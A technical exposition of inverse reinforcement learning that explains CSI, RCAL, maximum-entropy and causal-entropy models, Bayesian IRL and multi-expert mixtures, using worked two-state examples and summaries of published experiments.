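The transitions in step 2 can come from anyone, and they should include actions the expert would not take. Each r_i uses only the observed next state, whereas the formula averages over all possible next states. The resulting errors average to zero, and the regression smooths them out. Other methods that compute a reward from a Q-function, including the inverse soft Q-learning of *IQ-Learn* (2021), also need recorded next states.

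### The error bound

Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal under CSI's reward if both supervised steps are accurate. In the notation of the SCIRL bound, with values under the fitted reward,

0 ≤ E[ V*(s) − V^E(s) ] ≤ 1/(1−γ) · ( ε_c Δq + ε_R (1 + C*) )

- ε_c is the classification error, as before.
- Δq is the largest gap in any state between the highest and the lowest score.
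- ε_R is the regression error. In each state, take the largest absolute difference between the fitted reward and R_q over all actions, then average over the expert's states.
- C* is a concentration coefficient for a single policy, the one that is optimal for the fitted reward. It is close to 1 if that policy visits much the same states as the expert.

The classification term bounds how much value the expert gives up when the regression is perfect. Whenever the expert takes an action that the classifier would not have chosen, it loses the difference between the two actions' scores, which is at most Δq. This happens in a share ε_c of its steps, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1−γ). The sum runs along the expert's own path, so the term needs no concentration coefficient. The regression term has the factor 1 + C* because regression errors matter along both the expert's path and the optimal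 policy's, and the latter may lead through states that the expert rarely visits.

The bound can be much tighter than SCIRL's. With γ = 0.9, scores between −0.5 and 0.5, perfect regression and a classification error of 5%, it allows a shortfall of 0.5, while the SCIRL bound allowed 9 for rewards of about the same size. Klein gives two reasons why this comparison may overstate CSI's advantage. If the scores resemble real Q-values, their spread Δq may grow like 1/(1−γ). CSI's classifier also learns without any information about the dynamics, so its error may well be larger than that of SCIRL's classifier.

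Like SCIRL's, this guarantee concerns only criterion (a).

### Actions the expert never took

If all the transitions come from the expert, the regression has no samples for other actions and could assign them any reward, even a higher one than the expert's actions receive. To prevent this, CSI adds an artificial sample for every action not taken in each recorded state, with a reward equal to the lowest computed r_i minus 1.

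The error bound does not cover these samples, because they do not come from the reversed Bellman equation. They also give every mistake the same reward, whether it wastes a second or drives the car off the road.

Klein tested this expert-only version on the mountain car and the highway, with the same procedures as for SCIRL. On the mountain car, the two steps were a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a support vector regression with default settings. CSI did better than SCIRL with 10 expert transitions. With 30 or more, the two methods did not differ significantly at the 1% level, and both performed close to the expert. On the highway, CSI was slightly but significantly better than SCIRL at every data size from 49 transitions up. CSI also outperformed relative entropy IRL, clearly on the mountain car and more narrowly on the highway.

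### A reward that restates the policy

In the two-state example, CSI can learn a reward that doesn't distinguish A from B. If the classifier has a separate score for each action in each state, and the expert's action must lead by 1, the smallest possible scores are 0.5 for the expert's action and −0.5 for the other. The best score is then 0.5 in both states, so the reversed Bellman equation subtracts 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from every score. In both states, the expert's action gets a reward of 0.25 and the other action gets −0.75. The rule for untaken actions also gives 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.

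This result is perfect by the theorem's standard, because both errors are zero and the expert's policy is the only optimal one. But the reward only favors doing what the expert did and doesn't indicate that B is better than A. If somebody swaps the controls, an agent that plans with this reward still chooses "move" in A, so it gets stuck there as a clone would, collecting 0.25 per step forever.

The same thing happens whenever the highest score is the same number m in every state. The reward is then q(s,a) − γm, so taking the highest-scoring action in each state is optimal whatever the transitions are. Planning with this reward therefore gives the same policy as behavioural cloning but takes more computation.

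CSI did well on the highway even though its first step was the same ordinary classifier that had done so badly as a clone, probably because the best score varied between states. In a state without data, all the classifier's scores were zero, and a least-squares fit with the same features would leave the reward there at zero too. The expert's recorded actions would usually earn slightly more than zero, and the untaken ones much less. Klein's planner had the transition probabilities, so it could steer the car from unfamiliar states towards familiar ones and then copy the expert. This behaviour is useful, but it does not require the reward to reflect speed or collisions.

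### What the classifier leaves open

A classifier only compares actions within a state, so its scores need not be comparable across states. Adding a number b(s) to every score in state s changes no prediction, but it adds the potential-based shaping term b(s) − γ E[b(s′)] to the reward.

In the example, adding 1.5 to both scores in A and 3.5 to both scores in B gives twice the true Q-values. The reversed Bellman equation then gives 0 for both actions in A and 2 for both actions in B, which is twice the true reward. CSI failed to find this reward only because the classifier had no information about these two offsets.

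Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the relation between scores and rewards using set-policies, which handle ties by assigning each state a set of actions instead of a single one. The set-policy of a constant reward contains all the actions, so such a reward no longer explains an expert who takes only some of them. In this framework, they prove that imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent, in the sense that the reversed Bellman equation pairs each solution of one problem with exactly one solution of the other.

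The theorem justifies CSI's middle step for any score function, but it does not reduce the number of solutions. Many score functions predict the same actions, and each has its own reward, so the ambiguity about rewards becomes an ambiguity about scores. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, prove a version for softmax experts, with a smooth maximum in place of the ordinary one. They conclude that behavioural cloning already amounts to a kind of inverse reinforcement learning with no constraints on the reward. A method has to add such constraints to get more out of the demonstrations than a clone does.

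### When regression repairs the reward

We can add them in CSI's regression step. So far the regression could give each state and action its own reward, and it reproduced the computed samples exactly. A regression with fewer features has to give related states and actions similar rewards.

Features of the current state are not enough in the two-state example. If each action appears equally often in the data, the average sample is (0.25 − 0.75)/2 = −0.25 in both states, so the resulting reward is constant. If the expert's actions make up a larger share of the data for B than for A, B gets a higher reward, but only because of how the data were collected.

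Features of the outcome do better. Both of the expert's actions lead to B and both of the others lead to A, so the single feature "the next state is B" fits all four samples perfectly. The reward is −0.75 for landing in A and 0.25 for landing in B. These are the same numbers as before, but they now depend on the result of an action instead of its name. After the controls are swapped, an agent with this reward chooses "stay" in A, because that action now leads to B.

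Such a neat fit is unusual. In a corridor of three cells, for example, suppose the expert always goes right and keeps pressing against the wall once it reaches the last cell. The samples are again 0.25 for "right" and −0.75 for "left". The agent can land in the middle cell by going right from the first cell or left from the last one, so a regression on the cell in which the agent lands has to average the two samples there. It gives −0.75, −0.25 and 0.25 from left to right. This reward correctly makes the last cell the best, but it fits the samples imperfectly, so ε_R rises and the error bound gets worse even as the reward becomes more useful. This happens because the bound measures how faithfully the regression reproduces R_q, which is itself a poor reward in this case.

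So regression helps when its features describe what the expert cares about and recur in many situations. Someone has to choose such features, which makes CSI less appealing as a method that works with any classifier and any regression.

### RCAL: a preference for small rewards

Another place to add a constraint is the training of the classifier. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, introduced RCAL (reward-regularized classification for apprenticeship learning), which minimises

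J(q) = J_E(q) + (λ/N_P) Σ_j | q(s_j,a_j) − γ max_b q(s′_j,b) |

J_E is SCIRL's large-margin loss without the penalty on the norm of the weight vector. The second term is the average absolute value of the implied reward over N_P recorded transitions, which need not come from the expert. The constant λ scales this term.

Penalties on absolute values tend to produce many zeros, so RCAL favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most situations. Piot and colleagues chose this penalty because they wanted a classifier that could handle sparse rewards. In an earlier comparison, they had found that classifiers imitate well when the expert's reward gives frequent feedback, but that inverse methods do better when it is sparse.

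RCAL outputs a policy that takes the action with the highest score. RCAL uses the implied reward only to shape the scores and does no planning afterwards. One can still compute the reward from the scores, as in CSI.

The penalty links the scores in one state to those in the next. If a transition has an implied reward of zero, the score of its action equals the discounted best score in the state it leads to. An action that leads towards high-scoring states therefore gets a high score, even in states where the expert was never seen.

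In the two-state example, suppose the penalty covers all four possible transitions equally and λ is 0.1. RCAL's scores are then −1/3 for "stay" and 2/3 for "move" in A, and 4/3 for "stay" and 1/3 for "move" in B. The expert's action still scores 1 higher than the other action in both states. These scores imply the following rewards.

| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Average in A | Average in B |
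|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CSI | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| RCAL | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

The absolute values of the rewards add up to 2 for CSI and to 1.33 for RCAL. Rewarding each correct choice separately takes a larger total, because a reward for staying in B supports two of the expert's choices, going to B and staying there. RCAL's reward still depends on the names of the actions, so it would fail if the controls were swapped. But its averages for each state put the states in the right order, and a regression on state features would return those averages. An agent given the averages as its reward would go to B under either set of controls.

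This depends on having transitions for actions the expert did not take. If the penalty covers only the expert's transitions, a score of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes both parts of the loss zero, provided the best score in every other state is also 0. This works in any MDP with a consistent expert, so the penalty adds nothing to what the classifier could learn without it. Any benefit from expert-only data must come from limits on the score functions the program can represent or reach.

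Random transitions can also inflate RCAL's penalty, because it takes the absolute value of each sample before averaging. Suppose an action has a score of 0.9 and leads with equal probability to states whose best scores are 0 and 2. With γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, but the two possible samples are 0.9 and −0.9, so the average penalty is 0.9. RCAL thus penalises uncertainty about the next state as if it were reward. Piot and colleagues point out that, with enough data, the sampled penalty is at least as large as the true one, so a small sampled penalty still ensures a small implied reward. CSI avoids the problem because its regression averages the samples first.

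### Boosting and non-convexity

Piot and colleagues minimise the loss by boosting, which builds the score function as a sum of small decision trees. The scores start at zero. On each pass, the program raises the score of the expert's action, lowers that of the strongest competitor, and adjusts scores along the recorded transitions to bring the implied rewards closer to zero. It makes these changes by training a tree to predict their directions from the state and the action, then adding a small multiple of the tree to the scores. The trees replace hand-designed features, and thirty were enough in most of the experiments.

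The penalty makes the loss non-convex, so the program may stop at a solution that is not the best one. A convex function is never higher midway between two points than at both of them, but the penalty can be. For example, suppose the current score is 1, γ is 0.5, and the next state has two actions. The penalty is |1 − 0.5 × 2| = 0 when their scores are (2, 0) or (0, 2), and |1 − 0.5 × 1| = 0.5 when they are (1, 1), halfway between.

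*Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2016) shows that this loss is the difference of two convex functions. An algorithm can therefore replace the subtracted function with its tangent at the current point, minimise the resulting convex problem, and repeat. If each problem is solved exactly, the loss never increases. The paper compares this procedure with plain gradient descent on 2,000 data sets from ten randomly generated MDPs, with 100 updates for each method. The procedure gave the better policy 86.6% of the time. However, it guarantees only a local minimum, and the test used deterministic transitions, which avoid the bias from random next states.

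### The RCAL experiments

The 2014 experiments tested which method can turn a fixed set of recordings into a good policy. This is a harder test for SCIRL than the earlier highway study, in which a planner knew the transition probabilities. Here SCIRL and relative entropy IRL had to pass their rewards to least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which learns a policy from recorded transitions. Each policy was scored by the share of the expert's value it lost under the true reward. The experiments did not include CSI.

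On the highway, with five expert trajectories and no other data, LSPI did not converge because the data contained too little information about actions the expert avoids. The inverse methods therefore had rewards but no good policies. RCAL did better than the same boosted classifier without the penalty. Piot and colleagues then added 100 trajectories of 10 random actions each. With these, LSPI found good policies, and SCIRL and RCAL eventually performed about equally well, though RCAL needed less expert data to reach that level. RCAL now did much better than the plain classifier.

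They repeated both tests on 100 structured Garnets. Garnets are randomly generated MDPs, and in the structured version each action leads to a cluster of neighbouring states, as it might in a noisy physical system. The problems had two to five dimensions, up to 100,000 states, and a reward of 1 in a tenth of the states.

| Data | Highway | Structured Garnets |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | LSPI fails, so SCIRL does too; RCAL beats the plain classifier | RCAL best, slightly ahead of the plain classifier; SCIRL with LSPI poor |
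| Expert and 100 random trajectories | RCAL and SCIRL about equal, both far ahead of the plain classifier | RCAL clearly best |

SCIRL's failure on expert-only data is no evidence that its rewards were bad, since LSPI could not have optimised good ones either.

The results probably make RCAL look somewhat better than it is. Its penalty assumes a sparse reward, and the Garnet rewards were sparse by construction, while the highway reward was fairly sparse too. On the Garnets, the inverse methods also had to use generic Gaussian features centred on the recorded states, and Piot and colleagues suggest that these may not have suited the problems.

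The small gain from expert-only data on the Garnets is what one would expect if the penalty has little information to use there. Jarrett and colleagues found much the same with neural networks. They trained RCAL and a clone on records of intensive-care patients, using only the doctors' own decisions as data. With four treatment options, RCAL predicted 70.1% of held-out decisions and the clone 69.6%, with standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.6 points. With two options, RCAL did slightly worse than the clone on two of the measures. Jarrett and colleagues also object that RCAL's preference for sparse rewards biases the scores when the true reward is not sparse.

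### Fitting the offsets directly

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing offsets explicitly in the calculation. It follows the same cascade as CSI but for continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot hand. Instead of a classifier, it trains a diffusion policy, a model that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. For a softmax expert, this model shows how the Q-function changes with the action. Chen and colleagues prove that the model determines the Q-function only up to an unknown function b(s) of the state, the same offset that CSI leaves undetermined.

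They fit b(s) with a separate neural network that keeps the squared implied rewards small across recorded transitions and sets the value to zero in terminal states. A final regression then produces the reward. The condition that keeps squared rewards small closely resembles RCAL's penalty. Applied alone to CSI's scores in the two-state example, with all four transitions, it gives average rewards of −0.2 in A and 0.2 in B, which is the right order.

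Chen and colleagues tested the method on six maze and robot-manipulation tasks. The correlation between learned and true rewards averaged 0.77, against 0.69 for the best of eight other methods, and training typically took a third to half as long as with the fastest other method. When they left out the offset, performance fell on all the tasks they tried. The correlations are more informative about offsets, because a policy trained in the original environment can do well under a reward that merely restates what the expert did, but such a reward need not correlate with the true one.

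## What do likelihood models assume about the expert?

Predicting the expert's action leaves most of the reward undetermined, so CSI and RCAL have to supplement the classifier's scores. Likelihood methods instead add a model of how the expert chooses. The likelihood of a reward is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the recorded choices under that reward. Most of these models let the expert sometimes deviate from the best action, so the frequency of deviations gives information about how much the expert prefers one outcome to another.

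### The softmax expert

For the softmax expert, also called Boltzmann-rational, the probability of action a in state s is

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the expert's choices are. When τ is near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and when τ is very high, it chooses almost uniformly. An action whose Q-value is τ below another's is about 37% as likely to be chosen.

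The expert will also choose this way in the future, so its Q-values should allow for that. The soft Bellman equations do so:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

The only change from the ordinary Bellman equation is in V, where a smooth maximum replaces the highest Q-value. The smooth maximum is always higher, and the gap is largest, at τ ln|A|, when all the actions are equally good. Rawat and Rust note that these equations also have exactly one solution, which approaches the ordinary Bellman equation's solution as the temperature falls to zero.

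In the two-state example, suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let d be the reward of B minus that of A. With τ = 1, the values are

V_A = r_A + log( exp(0.5 V_A) + exp(0.5 V_B) )

V_B = r_B + log( exp(0.5 V_A) + exp(0.5 V_B) )

The logarithms are identical because the same two destinations are available from both states. Subtracting gives V_B − V_A = d. In either state, the action that leads to B is therefore ahead by 0.5d, and the expert takes it with probability

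sigmoid(d/2) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/2))

Under the true reward, where d = 1, an expert with temperature 1 heads for B only 62% of the time.

### Nine choices in ten

Suppose the recordings contain ten choices, and nine of them lead to B. The log-likelihood is

9 log sigmoid(d/2) + log(1 − sigmoid(d/2))

The likelihood is highest when the predicted share equals the observed share, so sigmoid(d/2) = 0.9 and d = 2 ln 9, or about 4.39. A constant reward has d = 0, which makes the recorded choices about 40 times less probable than they are at d = 2 ln 9.

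If all ten choices lead to B, the likelihood has no maximum. It keeps rising towards 1, from 0.935 at d = 10 to 0.9995 at d = 20, so a program that tries to maximise it will return a number that depends on when it stops. SCIRL with exact feature expectations returns (−1, 1) for the same data, so d = 2. But with a soft margin and any λ up to 0.4, SCIRL also returns d = 2 when only nine choices in ten lead to B. The margin, which the researcher chose, keeps the estimate finite, but it can also give a consistent expert and a slightly inconsistent one the same estimate.

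### Only the ratio of reward to temperature

Dividing both soft Bellman equations by τ shows that Q/τ and V/τ solve the same equations for the reward R/τ at temperature 1. The choice probabilities depend only on Q/τ, so doubling both the reward and the temperature doesn't change them. No number of recorded choices can therefore separate the scale of the reward from the temperature.

In the example, the probability of heading for B is sigmoid(d/(2τ)), so an expert that heads for B nine times in ten gives an estimate of 4.39 for d/τ. Researchers often set τ = 1, which measures rewards in units of the expert's temperature and makes experts hard to compare. If a second expert heads for B 99 times in 100, its estimated d/τ is 2 ln 99, or about 9.19. It may care about B about twice as much as the first expert does, or it may care equally and choose more carefully. To tell which, an observer needs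 outside information, such as a reward difference already known in some unit.

### Maximum entropy over paths

One argument for the softmax formula comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues wanted to match the expert's feature counts. Many distributions over paths match them, and some favour particular paths for no reason in the data. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where ζ is a path. Entropy is highest when all paths are equally likely, so this choice adds no preferences beyond what the feature counts require.

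The solution follows from a standard calculation. Attach a multiplier θ to each feature constraint and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero. With f(ζ) for the total features along the path, the result is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

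With deterministic transitions and no discounting, this is the softmax expert again. The log-probability of one choice is Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals R(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). When we add these log-probabilities along a path, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the start state. The path's probability is therefore proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

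The weights that match the expert's feature counts also maximise the likelihood, because the gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with discounting this holds for a modified likelihood, in which the choice at step t is raised to the power γ^t. For one recording of ten choices with a single deviation and γ = 0.5, the ordinary likelihood gives d = 4.39 wherever the deviation occurs, but the modified likelihood gives almost exactly 0 if the deviation comes first and about 13.9 if it comes last.

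### Three routes between two places

Some earlier softmax models used the ordinary Q-function instead of soft Q-values. They assume that the expert will act optimally from the next step on. This doesn't change the probabilities in the two-state example, but it does in an example from Ziebart and colleagues, where three equally good routes lead from one place to another. Route 3 splits off at the start, while routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and divide later.

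With ordinary Q-values, the two options at the first junction are equally valuable, so route 3 gets 50% of the probability and the other two routes get 25% each. On the return trip, the junctions come in a different order and the shares change. With soft Q-values, the shared stretch is worth ln 2 more because it leads to two good routes, and each route gets a third. Ziebart and colleagues object that the model with ordinary Q-values can make the best route less probable than a worse one. If route 1 is very slightly better than route 3, it gets about half as much probability as route 3.

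The path model also has a weakness in that it gives a group of routes more probability just because the group contains more routes. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which lane the driver uses, most people would probably count them as one, and splitting the probability evenly between that road and route 3 seems more sensible. The choice of which paths to represent separately on the map is therefore part of the assumption about the expert.

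Ziebart and colleagues tested both versions on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn. They fitted one set of weights for all the drivers, then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starts and destinations.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched to at least 90% |
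|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax with ordinary Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences between maximum entropy and the other models are significant at the 1% level. On geometric average, the maximum entropy model also gave the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the model with ordinary Q-values did. Ziebart and colleagues considered only "reasonably good paths" to save time, which may explain some of this advantage, because fewer alternatives then share the probability.

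### Why random transitions need causal entropy

Road networks are close to deterministic. For random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

An example from Gleave and Toyer, which they simplified from Ziebart's thesis, shows what can go wrong. An agent can reach a goal safely through a waypoint, or take a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a pit otherwise. The goal is worth 1 and the pit −100. If we count each reward once, without discounting, the three paths have these weights:

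- The safe path has weight e, and so probability 2/3.
- The shortcut to the goal has weight e/2, and so probability 1/3.
- The shortcut to the pit has weight exp(−100)/2, and so probability close to 0.

The model predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and practically always succeeds. No policy can achieve this, because the agent does not control the outcome. Increasing the penalty for the pit does not help, since the probability of the shortcut never falls below a third. To fit a careful expert who always avoids the shortcut, some other reward has to change, perhaps by making the waypoint attractive.

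The soft Bellman equations correctly assign the shortcut its expected value, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, against 1 for the safe path, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about 1 in 10²². The path model in effect replaces the expectation Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) with log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp V(s′). This gives the shortcut a value of 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, because the best outcome dominates an average of exponentials.

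*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) gives the general reason. Any distribution over paths that an agent can produce is a product of the agent's choice probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the distribution with the highest path entropy may not have that form. Path entropy is a poor criterion even for comparing real policies, because it adds the entropy of the transitions to the entropy of the choices and so favors actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition entropy "bonus entropy".

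Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, keep only the second part. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each action given what the agent knew when it acted. Maximising it while matching the expert's average features leads exactly to the soft Bellman equations. They also prove that, among all predictors that know only the transitions and those averages, the resulting predictor has the smallest worst-case error, measured by the log-probability of the expert's actions.

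If the true reward is linear in the features, a fitted softmax policy that matches the expert's features earns as much true reward as the expert, by Abbeel and Ng's argument, even if the expert is far from optimal. This guarantee doesn't cover an agent that fully optimises the learned reward, because that agent will behave differently from the softmax policy. Ziebart and colleagues extended the guarantee to the optimal policy in the special case of linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the optimal controller for the learned cost is at least as good as the demonstrations. They generated five demonstrations of hovering in a simulated helicopter by adding noise to a good controller's actions. The optimal controller for the learned cost was often better than these demonstrations, while maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

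The derivation assumes that every action has nonzero probability, which rules out an expert who heads for B ten times out of ten. Ziebart and colleagues note that requiring only an approximate feature match solves this problem. If the model's share of choices that lead to B can be up to 0.05 below the observed share, maximum entropy gives a share of 0.95, so d = 2 ln 19, or about 5.89.

### The same formula from economics

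Economists had derived the softmax formula in a different way, using dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust developed these models in 1987 from earlier work on one-off choices. In them, the agent always takes the best action, but the observer can't see part of its reward. In the standard version, which Rawat and Rust describe, every action receives a random shock ε(a) at each step. The agent sees these shocks and then picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

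The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest of many random quantities. They have mean zero and scale τ and, given the state, are independent across actions and steps. The difference between two shocks has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability is the sigmoid function. In the two-state example with τ = 1, the agent heads for B unless the other action's shock is larger by more than d/2, so it heads for B with probability sigmoid(d/2), as before. With more actions, the probabilities are softmax, and the expected value of the best option is τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), the smooth maximum in the soft Bellman equation.

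In this model, by contrast, the agent is on average as well off when it deviates as when it takes its usual action. When the agent takes an action that it chooses with probability p, the expected shock for that action is −τ ln p. The average shock is therefore 2.30 when the agent takes an action it chooses one time in ten, and 0.11 when it takes its usual action. The difference, 2.20, equals the Q-value the agent gives up by deviating when d = 4.39.

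Economists mainly want to know how people would respond to a new policy, so the reward must also apply in situations they have not observed. Rawat and Rust cite Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who fitted such a model to car ownership in Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been high and varied little. The model predicted that a lower tax on cars and a higher tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise total revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions.

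The assumptions about the shocks are mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel distribution and independence over time restrictive, and explain that alternatives such as normally distributed shocks require much more computation.

### Error, variety or unseen factors?

There are now three ways to understand why the expert sometimes deviates from the action with the highest Q-value:

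- *Error.* The expert wants to take the best action and sometimes fails.
- *Deliberate variety.* The expert values randomness in its own behaviour. Gleave and Toyer describe the causal-entropy model this way, as an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy.
- *Unseen factors.* The expert takes the best action every time, for reasons that the observer cannot see.

The same soft Bellman equations describe an expert who varies their choices deliberately and one who responds to factors the observer cannot see, so the observer cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. Models that attribute the variation to error often use ordinary Q-values, as Bayesian methods do, and their predictions then differ in cases like the three routes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake, but the maximum entropy argument does not require this, since it concerns what an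 observer should predict.

The distinction matters to someone who plans to build an agent to serve the expert's interests. In the two-state example, all three readings give d = 4.39 from nine choices in ten. The table shows the discounted value, starting from A, of three ways to behave. The rewards are 0 and 4.39, the temperature is 1, and the values include everything the expert cares about.

| Reading | Never deviate | Deviate at random one time in ten | Do what the expert does |
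|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.39 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Deliberate variety | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Unseen factors | 4.39 | 3.96 | 4.61 |

If the deviations are errors, the agent should remove them. If they are deliberate variety, it should reproduce them at the same rate. If they reflect unseen factors, copying the rate makes the agent's behavior worse, and the agent can match the expert only by identifying those factors.

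### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined a softmax likelihood with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the observer believes before seeing any demonstrations. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior distribution:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a likelihood based on ordinary Q-values and a parameter α, the inverse of the temperature, which it describes as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The likelihood has to include the softmax denominator, because the denominator changes with the reward, but the paper's formula for the posterior treats it as a constant. Taken literally, that formula would favour high rewards in every state, whatever the expert did.

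They suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior on a bounded range suits an observer with no information. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits problems in which most rewards are close to zero, and a Beta prior suits planning problems in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. For adventure games, they use a prior that links neighbouring states, because some differences between states hardly affect the reward. For example, once the player has the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked.

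A prior also keeps the estimate finite when all ten choices lead to B. With α = 1 and a Laplacian prior proportional to exp(−|r|/2) for each state's reward, the most probable d is 2 ln 9, the same value that maximum likelihood gave when nine of ten choices led to B. With 100 choices that all lead to B, the estimate rises to 2 ln 99.

Ramachandran and Amir state that Ng and Russell's method finds the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Both approaches penalize the absolute size of rewards, but they are only roughly equivalent. In the two-state example, Ng and Russell's estimate jumps from (−1, 1) to zero as the penalty grows, whereas the softmax estimate shrinks gradually.

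The full posterior contains more information than its peak. If the prior is uniform on rewards between −1 and 1, α = 1, and all ten choices lead to B, the posterior peaks at the edge of the allowed range, where d = 2. But the posterior mean of d is only about 1.07, and A still has a 4% probability of being the better state. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean over the peak because the posterior often has several peaks.

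If an observer is uncertain about the reward, the best policy is the optimal one for the posterior mean reward, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward and its average over the posterior therefore equals its value under the mean reward. This does not carry over to an environment with different transitions if the observer is uncertain about those too, because the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages.

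Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two kinds of expert, a reinforcement learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead, neither of which was a softmax expert. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and the resulting policies lost less value under those rewards. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution while the method used a uniform prior, so the result did not depend on choosing exactly the right prior.

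### Several kinds of expert

All of these models assume that every demonstration follows the same reward, with independent randomness at each step. This assumption fails when experts have lasting differences. Suppose half of the recordings come from experts who head for B 90% of the time, and the other half from experts who head for A 90% of the time. Overall, they head for B half the time, so maximum likelihood gives d = 0, which wrongly implies that every expert is indifferent between A and B.

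Babes-Vroman and colleagues addressed this in 2011 with a mixture model, in which there are K types of expert, each with its own reward. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the probability of a trajectory ζ in this kind of model as a weighted sum:

P(ζ) = Σ_k ρ_k P(ζ | R_k)

where ρ_k is the probability of type k. If we knew the type behind each trajectory, we could fit each reward separately, and if we knew the rewards, we could work out the types. As *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes, the method of Babes-Vroman and colleagues alternates between the two, using a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM):

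1. For each trajectory, compute the probability that it came from each type, given the current rewards.
2. For each type, run inverse reinforcement learning on the trajectories, weighted by these probabilities.

In the example, the two types have d = 4.39 and d = −4.39. A trajectory in which nine of ten choices lead to B is 9⁸ (about 43 million) times as probable under the first type as under the second, so it almost certainly belongs to the first. But if each recording contains only one choice, the two types fit no better than one indifferent expert. The method needs repeated choices by the same expert, and it assumes that the expert's reward stays the same throughout a trajectory.

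The versions that Babes-Vroman and colleagues tried also relied on discrete states. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* keeps the alternation but replaces the inner step with a method that can handle large continuous records, such as tutoring software logs.

An expert may also change its aims partway through a trajectory. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the recorded state–action pairs into groups, each with its own simple reward. The behaviour of a robot that visits one place and then another can then be described by two simple rewards instead of one complicated one. Such a model must favour few groups, because if every recorded choice could have its own reward, the model would fit any behaviour and be useless for prediction.

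## How is the likelihood maximised?

In the two-state example, one line of algebra gave the most probable reward. Larger problems have no such formula, so a program starts from some reward and improves it in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest. The gradient has a simple form, but computing it requires the policy a softmax expert would follow under the current reward.

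### The gradient

Take a softmax expert with temperature 1 and a reward w·φ(s,a). The log-probability of one choice is

log π(a_t|s_t) = w·φ(s_t,a_t) + γE[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_t)

Weight the choice at step t by γ^t, as in Gleave and Toyer's modified likelihood, and add up the choices along the expert's path. On average, the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the path model, which leaves only the value of the start state s₀:

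L(w) = w·μ_E − V_w(s₀)

The first term is the reward the expert collects. The second is the highest sum of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve.

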